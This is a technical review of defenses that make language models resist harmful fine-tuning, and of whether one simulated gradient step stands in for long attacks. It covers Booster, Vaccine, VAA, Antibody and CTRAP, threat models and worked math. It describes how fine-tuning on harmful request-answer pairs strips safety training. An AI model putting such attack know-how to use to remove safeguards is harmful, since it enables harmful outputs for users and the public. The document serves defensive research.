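# One-Step Weight Perturbations as Stand-ins for Multi-Step Harmful Fine-Tuning Attacks

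## Harmful fine-tuning and defenses trained against a simulated attack

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to some task. In harmful fine-tuning, the examples pair harmful requests with answers that comply, which makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, including ones not in the examples. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this with only ten such pairs, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

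One response is the alignment-stage defense, which changes safety training so that later harmful fine-tuning should fail. Many of these defenses simulate harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the model so that the simulated attack does less damage. In several well-known defenses, the simulated attack is a one-step perturbation, a single update of the weights. Real attacks take hundreds or thousands of updates, with data and often settings that the defender does not choose. These defenses therefore assume that the first step stands in reasonably well for the rest.

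### Steps, epochs and LoRA

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which together turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. Training compares those probabilities with the words that actually follow in an example and condenses the mismatch into one number, the loss. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way downhill:

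$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $g$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. Trainers usually compute the gradient on a small batch of examples at each step rather than on the whole dataset. One pass through the dataset is an epoch, so the number of steps is the number of examples divided by the batch size, times the number of epochs.

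The attack horizon is the number of training steps in an attack. *Booster* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) simulates a customer who supplies 1,000 examples, which are used for 20 epochs in batches of 10, for a total of 2,000 steps. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) goes through 9,000 examples three times in batches of eight, for a total of 3,375 steps. The horizon is a slightly imprecise measure of an attack, because a step at ten times the learning rate moves the weights roughly ten times as far, so two attacks with the same horizon can produce quite different weights.

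Which weights an attack updates also matters. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting in *Booster*, its LoRA correction has about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. LoRA is cheap enough for a provider to run for every customer, and much of the defense literature tests against it. But LoRA limits the changes an attacker can make, so withstanding a LoRA attack doesn't show that a defense would withstand full-parameter fine-tuning.

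### Who controls the attack

In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples, the provider trains its own safety-trained model on them, and the customer uses the result through the provider's servers. In the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that customers control their data but not the training algorithm or its settings. They think customers more often upload harmful examples without noticing than on purpose. They also consider a customer who does it deliberately to frame the provider, since the harmful answers come from the provider's servers.

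Usually only a fraction of the upload is harmful, and the rest teaches an ordinary task. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a strict version of this setting, in which the defender controls only the safety training before fine-tuning, never sees the upload, and does not know what fraction of it is harmful. The fine-tuned model still performs the customer's task well, so checking task accuracy does not reveal that the model is no longer safe.

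The provider fixes the batch size and the number of epochs, but the customer can still increase the number of fine-tuning steps by uploading more data. At the *Booster* settings, uploading 2,500 examples instead of 1,000 would increase the number of steps from 2,000 to 5,000.

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses all control over the model. In the threat model of Zloczower and colleagues, the attacker chooses the data, training objective, optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), learning rate and number of updates. The defender is at a disadvantage because it must commit to one set of weights first, and the attacker examines those weights before deciding how long to train. Someone who steals a private model is in the same position as this attacker.

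Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that even this attacker has a bounded computing budget, and give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example. They reason that anyone with a significant share of the compute used for the original training could train a model without safeguards from scratch. That share is a sensible upper limit but a very high one, since a few thousand fine-tuning steps use very little compute compared with the original training of a large model.

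Researchers have mixed the two settings. Huang and colleagues designed Booster for the service, and others have since tested it as if the protected model's weights were public. A failure in those tests bears on whether one step can represent a long, freely chosen attack, but it does not by itself refute the designers' claims about a provider who controls the training settings.

### Measuring the damage

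Two losses track how an attack changes the model's predictions. Harmful loss, which the attacker lowers, is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over harmful answers to harmful requests, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$ after the request $x$. Alignment loss, which the defender lowers, is the same average over safe answers.

In their survey, Huang and colleagues show that both losses change in a safety-trained Llama-2 model with seven billion weights. Harmful loss fell with more steps of fine-tuning on harmful data, both on the training examples and on held-out harmful examples. Fine-tuning on a harmless sentiment task raised harmful loss slightly. In a separate comparison, alignment loss rose with the share of harmful data in the fine-tuning mix. Harmful fine-tuning therefore weakens the model's refusals and also makes it better at producing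 harmful answers, and a defense can target either effect.

Losses are convenient because a defender can compute their gradients, but the text the model writes matters most. Huang and colleagues measure how harmful that text is with a harmful score. They give the fine-tuned model 1,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails, a public dataset of risky questions with safe and unsafe answers, and a moderation model (a classifier for unsafe text) labels each reply. The score is the share of replies labeled unsafe. In a check reported in the survey, the classifier missed 7.71% of harmful data and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless data, so a gap of a point or two between two defenses probably deserves little weight.

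Attack success rate (ASR) is a similar share under a different judge. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, a large language model grades each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a success. Zloczower and colleagues instead average a continuous grade between 0 and 1. A score of 30% in one study is therefore not equivalent to 30% in another. Scores are worth comparing only within a study, between a defended model and an undefended one (the same model with ordinary safety training only) under the same attack.

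Evaluating a defense requires measuring the model's capability as well as its harmfulness. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get excellent resistance by overwriting the model with noise, but nobody could use the result. The attacker also wants a competent model, so an attack that leaves the model incoherent has failed, however the judge scores its output. Some defenses try to cause this failure by arranging the weights so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general ability. A low harmful score can therefore come from a model that still refuses or from one that produces gibberish. Only a capability test, such as accuracy on standard question sets or on the customer's task, can distinguish the two.

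### Why defenders simulate the attack, and why they stop at one step

Ordinary safety training lowers alignment loss at the current weights but does not directly constrain it at the weights an attacker will reach by fine-tuning. The defender cannot train against the real attack, because it comes later and uses unknown data. However, the defender is usually assumed to have a separate collection of harmful requests and answers, similar in kind to the attacker's but with different examples. Simulating an attack with that collection at least shows where the weights might go.

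Zloczower and colleagues write the general recipe as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h)$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss for safety and usefulness at the weights $\theta$. The simulated attack, run on the defender's harmful data $\mathcal{D}_h$, produces attacked weights $\theta'$. The penalty $R$ is large when the attacked model has some property that the defender dislikes, such as no longer refusing harmful requests, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The formula allows a simulated attack of any length. Booster uses one step on harmful data, an approach similar to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model at roughly the worst point near its current weights. Vaccine, an earlier related method, perturbs the model's internal activations.

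Simulating a long attack is slow because the defender has to rerun the simulation as the model changes. Booster's safety training makes about 10,000 updates, each of which needs three gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. Huang and colleagues measured 1.86 hours for Booster's safety training, against 0.54 for ordinary safety training. If each update instead simulated a fresh attack of 2,000 steps, it would need about 2,002 gradient computations. The whole run would need about 20 million and take more than seven weeks on the same hardware.

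Finding exactly how a change in the starting weights alters the end point of an attack requires still more computation, because the defender must differentiate through every step, and each step introduces second derivatives of the loss. Tamirisa and colleagues, who simulate 64 steps, say that differentiating through all of them may not be feasible. They treat the attack's total change to the weights as a fixed shift and ignore how it depends on the starting weights. Booster makes a similar approximation for its single step.

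A threefold increase in computation is acceptable because the provider incurs it only once. The resulting model can serve as the base for millions of fine-tuning requests, whereas a defense applied during or after fine-tuning adds work to every request. A developer who releases open weights can apply a defense only before release.

Still, the argument that multi-step simulation takes too much compute is weaker than the seven weeks suggest. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* says that running a new many-step attack at every defense update is computationally prohibitive, but in its own timings one-step Booster took 3.32 hours, while TAR, the multi-step defense of Tamirisa and colleagues, took 2.50 (ordinary safety training took 1.00). TAR did need more memory, about 71 gigabytes against 54. The likely explanation for the timings is that total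 compute depends on the number of defense updates as well as the length of each simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues built their refusal safeguard with only 100 updates. A defender can also reuse one simulated attack for many updates. The paper's own defense, Patcher, does this with 300-step attacks and finishes in 2.25 hours. One-step attacks take the least compute per update, but longer simulations can still be practical.

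### Resistance up to a budget, and at any budget

A model that withstands 2,000 steps may or may not withstand 20,000, so a claim of resistance means little until someone attaches a budget to it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, made the budget part of the definition. The defender first picks a measure of harmfulness $f$ and a ceiling $\phi$ that it must not exceed. A model $M^*$ has strong resistance if it stays under the ceiling after any number of harmful training steps:

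$$f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for all } t$$

Under weak resistance, the model can eventually cross the ceiling. The defender tries to delay this for as many steps as possible, ideally until the attack requires more resources than the attacker has.

Their other conditions rule out trivial ways of resisting the attack. Stability requires the immunized model to do harmless tasks about as well as before. Generalization requires the model to resist harmful data that the defender did not use, either from the same domain or from a different one, which is harder. Trainability, an optional condition, requires that the model can still learn harmless tasks at about the normal pace.

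Running an attack can never establish strong resistance, because every run ends after a finite number of steps. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own 3,375-step attack and warn that resistance at one training budget is not evidence of resistance at a larger one. For strong resistance, Rosati and colleagues look to methods such as cryptographic locks that prevent unauthorized changes to the weights. Some recent work aims only for weak resistance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, describes its defense as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

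The limit set on the attacked model's harmfulness matters as much as the number of attack steps. Rosati and colleagues suggest setting it at the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A laxer standard requires only that the attacked model end up less harmful than an undefended one would. They doubt that meeting this standard should count as a defense, though they accept it as an early research goal. Comparisons between defended and undefended models test only the laxer standard, so they can show that a one-step defense helps but not that the attacked model is safe.

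The laxer comparison is still the useful one for judging the single step as a stand-in. It measures how far one simulated step lowers the harmful loss of several models, some defended and some not. The same real attack is then run on all of them, with harmfulness and capability recorded along the way. If the single step is a good proxy, the models whose harmful loss falls least should also be the least harmful after ten real steps, after a hundred, and so on until the ordering no longer holds.

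The question for experiments is whether lower damage after one simulated step predicts lower damage after a real attack, and up to how many steps. The prediction could fail because a one-step defense trains the model to limit damage from the simulated step, and it may do so by protecting only against small weight changes, which a long attack soon exceeds. A defended model may also resist the attack for an unrelated reason, such as extra data in its safety training, so the cleanest experiments vary only the length of the simulated attack.

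## How defenses build a simulated attack from one gradient step

The designer of a one-step defense chooses which loss the step uses, whether the step raises or lowers that loss, and whether it changes the model's weights or something else. These choices determine what kind of attacker the defense prepares the model for. The formula for the step varies much less, and most designers take it from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

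### The SAM step

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, were trying to make image classifiers more accurate on new images, a problem that involves no attacker. A large network can usually reach a low training loss at many different settings of its weights, and some of these settings do worse than others on new data. Foret and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. They therefore look for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

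$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(w + \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a shift of the weights and $\|\epsilon\|$ is its length. Finding the truly worst shift would be a hard optimization problem at every update, so they approximate the loss near $w$ by a straight line:

$$L(w + \epsilon) \approx L(w) + \epsilon^\top \nabla L(w)$$

Only the last term depends on the shift. It equals the length of $\epsilon$ times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when $\epsilon$ points along the gradient and is as long as the limit allows:

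$$\epsilon^* = \rho \, \frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}$$

Suppose a model has two weights and a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5. With $\rho = 0.1$, the shift is (0.06, 0.08), and the straight-line estimate of the rise in loss is 0.5. Because the shift has the same length however steep the loss is, dividing the gradient by ten would leave the shift unchanged but reduce the estimated rise to 0.05.

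Training then lowers the loss at the shifted point. Foret and colleagues compute the gradient at $w + \epsilon^*$ and apply it to the original weights $w$, so each update takes two gradient computations instead of the usual one. The exact gradient has another term because $\epsilon^*$ depends on $w$, but they drop it to save computation. Keeping the term made the results worse in an initial experiment, which surprised them.

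Substituting $\epsilon^*$ into the straight-line formula gives $L(w) + \rho\|\nabla L(w)\|$, so to first order, SAM minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its steepness.

### Vaccine and VAA: uphill on refusals

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) gave a Llama-2 model the same refusal examples before and after fine-tuning and compared the outputs of its attention layers, which combine information from different words. These outputs moved further when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples. Huang and colleagues call this movement harmful embedding drift and conjecture that it breaks the refusals. They model fine-tuning as adding a matrix $\tilde W$ to a layer's weights, which moves the layer's output for an input $x$ by $\tilde W x$.

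Vaccine imitates this drift during safety training by shifting the layer outputs directly and leaving the weights where they are. If $e_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $f$ is the alignment loss, the shift is

$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho \, \frac{\nabla_{e_l} f}{\|(\nabla_{e_1} f, \dots, \nabla_{e_L} f)\|}$$

This is the SAM formula with activations in place of weights. The denominator covers all $L$ layers, so they share one budget $\rho$, and a layer whose output has more effect on the alignment loss gets a larger share. Each update takes two passes through the model. The first finds the shifts that would raise the alignment loss fastest. The second runs the model on the same refusal examples with those shifts added and computes the change to the weights.

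Vaccine needs no harmful answers, since both passes use refusals, but it imitates fine-tuning only loosely. A fine-tuned layer applies the same $\tilde W$ to every input, whereas Vaccine computes new shifts for each batch, so it can train against combinations of shifts that no single weight change would produce. The shifts also carry no information about which way harmful data would push the model.

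*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (VAA) perturbs the weights but still computes the gradient step on refusals. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) observed that harmful fine-tuning erodes some refusals more than others. The model repeatedly gives harmful answers to some safety examples across different customer tasks and shares of harmful data, and the loss on these examples is also more sensitive to changes in the weights. To find such examples in advance, they fine-tune a safety-trained model on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, with 10% harmful data mixed in. They put any safety example that the model answers harmfully at some point during this run into a vulnerable group and the rest into a second group.

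Safety training then starts, with a SAM step for each group $i$:

$$(1-\lambda)\, f_i(w) + \lambda\, f_i(w + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i = \alpha \, \frac{\nabla f_i(w)}{\|\nabla f_i(w)\|}$$

During training, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns the refusals and then learns to keep them under the shift. A sampler picks the group for each batch and raises the odds of whichever group currently has the higher loss. VAA includes a realistic multi-step attack, but Chen and colleagues use it only to sort the data. The attack in the training objective is one gradient ascent step on the alignment loss.

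### How a relearning attack becomes a SAM problem

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as hazardous biology. The relearning attack is its version of harmful fine-tuning: someone fine-tunes the model on a few examples of the removed material, and the knowledge comes back. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) rewrite this attack as a SAM problem and give the most explicit argument in this literature for treating a SAM step as an attack.

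Ordinary unlearning minimizes $\ell_f(w) + \lambda \ell_r(w)$. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted material, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model is still good at everything else. The relearning attacker takes the unlearned weights $w_u$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta \; \ell_{\text{relearn}}(w_u + \delta)$$

on a small subset of the forget data. Fan and colleagues suppose that the attacker wants the exact opposite of the defender, so that $\ell_{\text{relearn}} = -\ell_f$. Minimizing $-\ell_f$ is the same as maximizing $\ell_f$. They then limit $\delta$ to length $\rho$, let the attacker use the whole forget set, and put the attack inside the defender's objective:

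$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \; \ell_f(w + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(w)$$

The maximization is the same as in SAM but uses the forget loss, and the same straight-line approximation gives $\delta^* = \rho \nabla \ell_f / \|\nabla \ell_f\|$. The retain loss is evaluated at the unshifted weights.

Of these substitutions, letting the attacker use more data does little harm because it favors the attacker. Setting $\ell_{\text{relearn}} = -\ell_f$ is a convenience, since many attackers would instead run ordinary fine-tuning on the removed text, as Fan and colleagues recognize. The limit on $\delta$ matters most, because the defender sets it and an attacker who holds the weights can move them further than $\rho$. The reformulation therefore justifies SAM as a defense against an attacker who makes a small change, but it leaves open how much of a long fine-tuning run that defense covers.

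Unlike Vaccine and VAA, this method computes its step from the material the attacker wants to recover. If the forget loss were the negative of the harmful loss $h$, a step that increased it would reduce $h$, as harmful fine-tuning does. Fan and colleagues mainly use a more elaborate forget loss, negative preference optimization, which treats the unwanted answers as examples of what the model should not prefer.

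### Booster: downhill on harmful answers

Booster takes the step down the harmful loss directly. Huang and colleagues call a single update on harmful data a harmful perturbation, and their objective penalizes how far it lowers the harmful loss:

$$\min_w \; f(w) + \lambda \big( h(w) - h(w') \big), \qquad w' = w - \alpha \, \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}$$

By default, $\lambda = 5$ and the step length $\alpha$ is 0.1. The penalty depends only on how much the step lowers the harmful loss, not on how high that loss is. If the loss falls from 2.0 at $w$ to 1.7 at $w'$, the penalty adds 1.5 to the objective. If it falls from 1.0 to 0.95, the penalty adds only 0.25, even though the second model assigns harmful answers a higher probability both before and after the step. Only the alignment loss $f$ discourages harmful answers at the released weights. In Huang and colleagues' measurements,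 the Booster model began the attack with a lower harmful loss than the undefended model.

Booster's three gradient computations per update are:

1. The gradient of the alignment loss, $\nabla f(w)$, on a batch of refusals.
2. The gradient of the harmful loss, $\nabla h(w)$, on a batch of harmful answers. Rescaling it to length $\alpha$ and subtracting it from the weights gives the attacked weights $w'$.
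3. The gradient of the harmful loss again, on the same harmful batch, at $w'$.

The trainer then returns to the original weights and updates them with $\nabla f(w) + \lambda(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w'))$.

As in SAM, this is not quite the gradient of the stated objective, because it ignores how $w'$ moves when $w$ moves. Huang and colleagues take this shortcut from meta-learning (training a model so that it will do well after further training). Writing $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $h$, and $u$ for the harmful gradient rescaled to length 1, the full gradient of the penalty is

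$$\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w') \; + \; \frac{\alpha}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\, H (I - u u^\top)\, \nabla h(w')$$

and Booster keeps only the first two terms.

The shortcut loses little accuracy when the step is short. The difference it keeps is about $\alpha H u$. In the term it drops, the factor $I - uu^\top$ removes the part of $\nabla h(w')$ that points along $u$, which is nearly all of it when $w'$ is close to $w$, and what remains of the term shrinks as $\alpha^2$. However, the dropped term is also divided by the length of the harmful gradient, which Booster's training tends to reduce. With a fixed $\alpha$, the shortcut should therefore become less accurate as the defense succeeds.

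The quantity $Hu$ is the gradient of $\|\nabla h(w)\|$, as Fan and colleagues derive for the forget loss. Stepping against this gradient flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. Zloczower and colleagues accordingly describe Booster's penalty as, to first order, the length of the harmful gradient. To that order, the penalty reflects only how steep the harmful loss is at the start of the attack.

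The simulated step differs from the first step of a real run. It uses a plain gradient on purely harmful data and always has length 0.1. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's data are 90% harmless by default, and the optimizer is AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately.

### Antibody and CTRAP: other conditions after the same step

Once a defender has the attacked weights $w'$, the training objective can reward any property of the model at those weights. Booster rewards the model when its harmful loss has barely changed after the simulated step. Two later defenses keep this step but reward different properties.

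In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) derive Booster's penalty from the sharpness of the harmful loss, which they define as the loss at $w$ minus its lowest value within a distance $\rho$. They look for the model with the lowest alignment loss among those where this sharpness is as small as possible. To find the lowest nearby value, they take one normalized step downhill, which gives the same penalty as Booster, $h(w) - h(w')$. Unlike Booster, Antibody recomputes the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, at every update. If the alignment gradient already reduces sharpness enough, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, it is just large enough to guarantee a required decrease. Nguyen and colleagues point out that with a constant $\lambda$, the update is the same as Booster's.

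They then add a second term. At the attacked weights, the model should still give a generic refusal to the harmful requests in the defender's data:

$$f(w) + \lambda_t\,\big(h(w) - h(w')\big) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}}\; \ell_{\text{refusal}}(w')$$

The trainer computes the gradient of the refusal loss at $w'$ and ignores how $w'$ depends on $w$. The refusal loss is closer to what a user of the attacked model would notice, because it concerns the model's reply and not only the slope of a loss.

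Nguyen and colleagues say that even small harmful gradients can add up over many updates, so Antibody supplements the flattened loss with a second stage that runs during customer fine-tuning. This stage compares the likelihood the model assigns to each training answer with the likelihood it assigns to a refusal, and gives little weight to examples where the refusal is more likely. The refusal term in safety training is meant to keep this comparison reliable once harmful updates begin. Only a provider who runs the fine-tuning can use the second stage, so only the first stage protects downloaded weights.

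CTRAP, short for collapse trap, rewards nearly the opposite of what Booster rewards. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that a capable model can relearn whatever a defender removes, so they want harmful fine-tuning to ruin the model altogether. Their collapse loss is low when the model predicts one fixed token, such as the word "error", whatever the preceding text. The objective is

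$$\ell(w; \mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(w - \alpha \nabla h(w); \; \mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}\big)$$

with $\mathcal{D}_{\text{general}}$ a set of ordinary conversations. Training finds the harmful direction, takes a small step along it, and measures how close the resulting model is to repeating "error". The ordinary alignment term, which includes helpful conversations, keeps the released model fluent.

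Yi and colleagues multiply the harmful gradient by $\alpha$ without normalizing it first. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a gradient of length 2 gives a step of length 0.2, and one of length 0.02 gives a step of length 0.002. Their simulated attack is therefore weaker wherever the harmful loss is flat, while Booster's step has the same length everywhere.

A first-order expansion shows how the trap is supposed to work. The collapse term is approximately

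$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(w) - \alpha\, \nabla \ell_{\text{collapse}}(w)^\top \nabla h(w)$$

Training can lower the second part by lining up the two gradients, so that moving toward harmful answers also means moving toward collapse. The first part is a side effect that pulls the released model itself toward collapse, and the alignment term has to counteract it. Yi and colleagues count three gradient evaluations per update, which suggests that they also ignore how the step depends on $w$. This omission matters more here than in Booster, because the product of the two gradients can change when either gradient changes, and the shortcut includes only changes in the collapse gradient.

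A single real update is unlikely to make a fluent model repeat a word, but Yi and colleagues expect the damage to build up as harmful updates continue in the same general direction. CTRAP therefore depends on extrapolation from one step even more clearly than Booster does.

### Using two simulated steps in one update

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a paper for a November 2026 workshop, still uses the one-step construction. It introduces VaccineBooster, which applies Vaccine's shift and Booster's step in the same training update. The trainer computes the harmful gradient, moves the weights a distance of 0.1 along the harmful direction, computes the harmful gradient again and restores the weights. It then makes two passes on refusals, one to find the activation shifts and one to compute the alignment gradient with those shifts in place. The final update adds $\lambda$ times the difference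 between the two harmful gradients to the alignment gradient. Each update takes about four passes in total.

The trainer undoes the weight step before shifting the activations, so the two perturbations are never applied together. VaccineBooster therefore trains against two separate one-step attacks rather than a two-step attack. Huang and colleagues had already tried combining Vaccine and Booster, which also required one more pass than Booster alone.

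The newer hybrid's settings make it quite different from a sum of the two original methods. Its default $\lambda$ is 0.001, compared with 5 in Booster, and the largest value in its experiments is 0.1, so Booster's part of the update may have contributed very little. Vaccine's part is stronger than in the original because the hybrid rescales the shift in each layer separately, giving every layer the full budget $\rho = 2$. Over the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, the combined shift has a length of about 11, more than the largest budget (10) that Huang and colleagues tried for Vaccine. The hybrid's results are therefore weak evidence of how the two steps would interact at their usual strengths.

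### Two different models of the attacker

These defenses share most of their algebra, but the step does not always stand for the same thing.

| Defense | Loss the step follows | Direction | What the step moves | What training lowers afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Alignment loss | Up | Activations | Alignment loss under the shift |
| VAA | Alignment loss of one group | Up | Weights | A mix of alignment loss with and without the shift |
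| SAM-based unlearning | Forget loss | Up | Weights | Forget loss after the step |
| Booster | Harmful loss | Down | Weights | The drop in harmful loss |
| Antibody | Harmful loss | Down | Weights | The drop in harmful loss, and refusal loss after the step |
| CTRAP | Harmful loss | Down | Weights | Collapse loss after the step |

In Vaccine and VAA, the step is the change that damages refusals fastest, while in Booster, Antibody and CTRAP, it is the change that most rapidly increases the likelihood of harmful answers. A defense that is good against one of these two attackers can be poor against the other.

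The two losses can move almost independently. Suppose a model refuses a request with near certainty, and the probability of one harmful answer rises from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-10}$. The total harmful loss on that answer falls sharply, by about 46, while the alignment loss barely changes. Conversely, the alignment loss can rise because the model words its refusals differently or starts to write nonsense, neither of which helps an attacker.

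Under a linear approximation, a worst-case weight step of length $\rho$ raises the alignment loss $f$ by $\rho\|\nabla f\|$. A harmful step of the same length changes it by $-\rho\|\nabla f\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients of the alignment loss and the harmful loss. If the cosine is −0.2, the harmful step does a fifth as much damage to refusals as the worst-case step.

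The worst-case step is therefore the more cautious choice for protecting refusals, because it covers every direction, including those of attackers whose data look nothing like the defender's. But much of the resistance it builds may be in directions that no attacker takes, and it doesn't directly limit how fast the harmful loss falls. Also, the alignment loss is close to zero after safety training (around 0.004 in the Vaccine experiments), so its gradient is probably small and heavily dependent on the batch. Rescaling turns even a tiny gradient into a full-length step, so the direction of that step may not mean much.

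A harmful step moves the weights in roughly the direction an attack would start in, as long as the attacker's data resemble the defender's. In Booster's tests, both sets of data come from the same collection. An attacker with a different kind of harmful data would start in another direction, and penalizing the slope in the defender's direction might not slow that attack. If Vaccine fails under long fine-tuning, that is therefore weak evidence about Booster's step, and vice versa.

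### Four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defenses into four loss templates by how each represents the future attacker in its training objective. They write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ for a loss that covers both refusals and ordinary usefulness, and $\mathcal{L}_c$ for the usefulness part alone.

Template 1 trains the model to stay aligned under any small perturbation $\delta$ from some set $\Delta$:

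$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(w + \delta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(w)$$

The perturbation may apply to weights or to activations. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-based unlearning belong here.

Template 2 tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(w) - \beta\, \mathcal{L}_h(w) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(w; \mathcal{D}_h)$$

One type of defense raises the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ and adds a term that removes useful structure from the model's activations on harmful data. RepNoise, for example, pushes those activations toward random noise.

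Template 3 is the recipe from the previous section, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(w) + \lambda R(w')$, in which a simulated attack produces $w'$. Booster, Antibody and CTRAP simulate the attack with one gradient step, while TAR and an earlier method, MLAC, use many.

Template 4 has no simulated attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(w) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(w; \mathcal{D}_h, \mathcal{D}_c)$$

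The coupling term ties progress on harmful data to damage on the harmless data $\mathcal{D}_c$. SEAM trains the gradients of the two losses to oppose each other. SDD gets a similar effect through its training data, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. Undoing this behavior should also hurt the model's ability to follow instructions.

The templates classify objectives by their form, so they do not separate the two models of the attacker. SAM-based unlearning shares template 1 with Vaccine, although its step is computed from the material an attacker wants to recover. The difference between templates 1 and 3 is also small in practice. Solving template 1's maximization with a single gradient step produces a one-step simulated attack, and Zloczower and colleagues list Antibody under template 3 while describing its flatness term as related to template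 1. The classification is more useful for showing which parts of an objective depend on the length of the attack. In template 3, the number of simulated steps is separate from the penalty $R$, so a researcher can replace Booster's single step with fifty without changing the rest of the objective.

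## What theory says about replacing many steps with one

The case for simulating one step starts from a simple sum. If an attack takes the model through the weights $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_T$, the total fall in harmful loss $h$ is the sum of the falls at each step:

$$h(w_0) - h(w_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big( h(w_t) - h(w_{t+1}) \big)$$

If no step can lower the harmful loss by more than 0.0002, then 2,000 steps can't lower it by more than 0.4. A defender who limited every step this much would not need to simulate a long attack.

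Huang and colleagues reason roughly that if a model's harmful loss barely falls after Booster's simulated step, it should also fall little during real fine-tuning.

The sum limits how far the loss falls, but where the loss ends up also depends on where it starts. After 10,000 updates of safety training, Booster's model had a harmful loss of 1.74 on the defender's data, against 3.92 for the undefended model. An attacker would have to lower the undefended model's loss by about 2.2 to reach the level where Booster's model starts. Slowing the attacker is therefore useful only if the released model refuses firmly to begin with.

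A bigger problem is that the argument needs a small fall at every $w_t$, but the penalty measures the fall only at the defender's current weights. Safety training applies the penalty at about 10,000 successive settings of the weights, but the attacker starts from the last of these and has no reason to revisit the others. The objective therefore does not control the fall at $w_{100}$ or $w_{1000}$. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, which uses the same simulated step, describes the step as measuring progress "near the current weights".

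### An invented example

Suppose a model has a single weight, and $x$ is the distance an attacker has moved it from its released value. A defender can choose between two models with these harmful losses:

$$A(x) = 5 - x \qquad\qquad B(x) = 5 - x^2 - 0.01x$$

These losses are invented, and $B$ is chosen to be difficult for a one-step defense. $A$ falls at a constant rate, while $B$ is almost flat at the start and gets steeper as the weight moves. The defender simulates one step of length 0.1, and the attacker then runs plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1.

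| Attack | Fall in A | Fall in B |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated step of length 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 10 real steps | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| 20 real steps | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 30 real steps | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 33 real steps | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The defender prefers $B$, which looks like an excellent choice for 30 steps, but by step 33 $B$ has lost more than $A$. This happens because the attacker's update for $B$ is $x \to 1.2x + 0.001$, so the distance moved starts very small and grows by about 20% per step.

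Making the start flatter doesn't help much. If the defender cuts the initial slope of $B$ from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attacker needs only about 25 more steps to get equally far, because growing 20% per step for 25 steps multiplies the slope by about 100. In this example, the delay grows with the logarithm of the defender's measured improvement.

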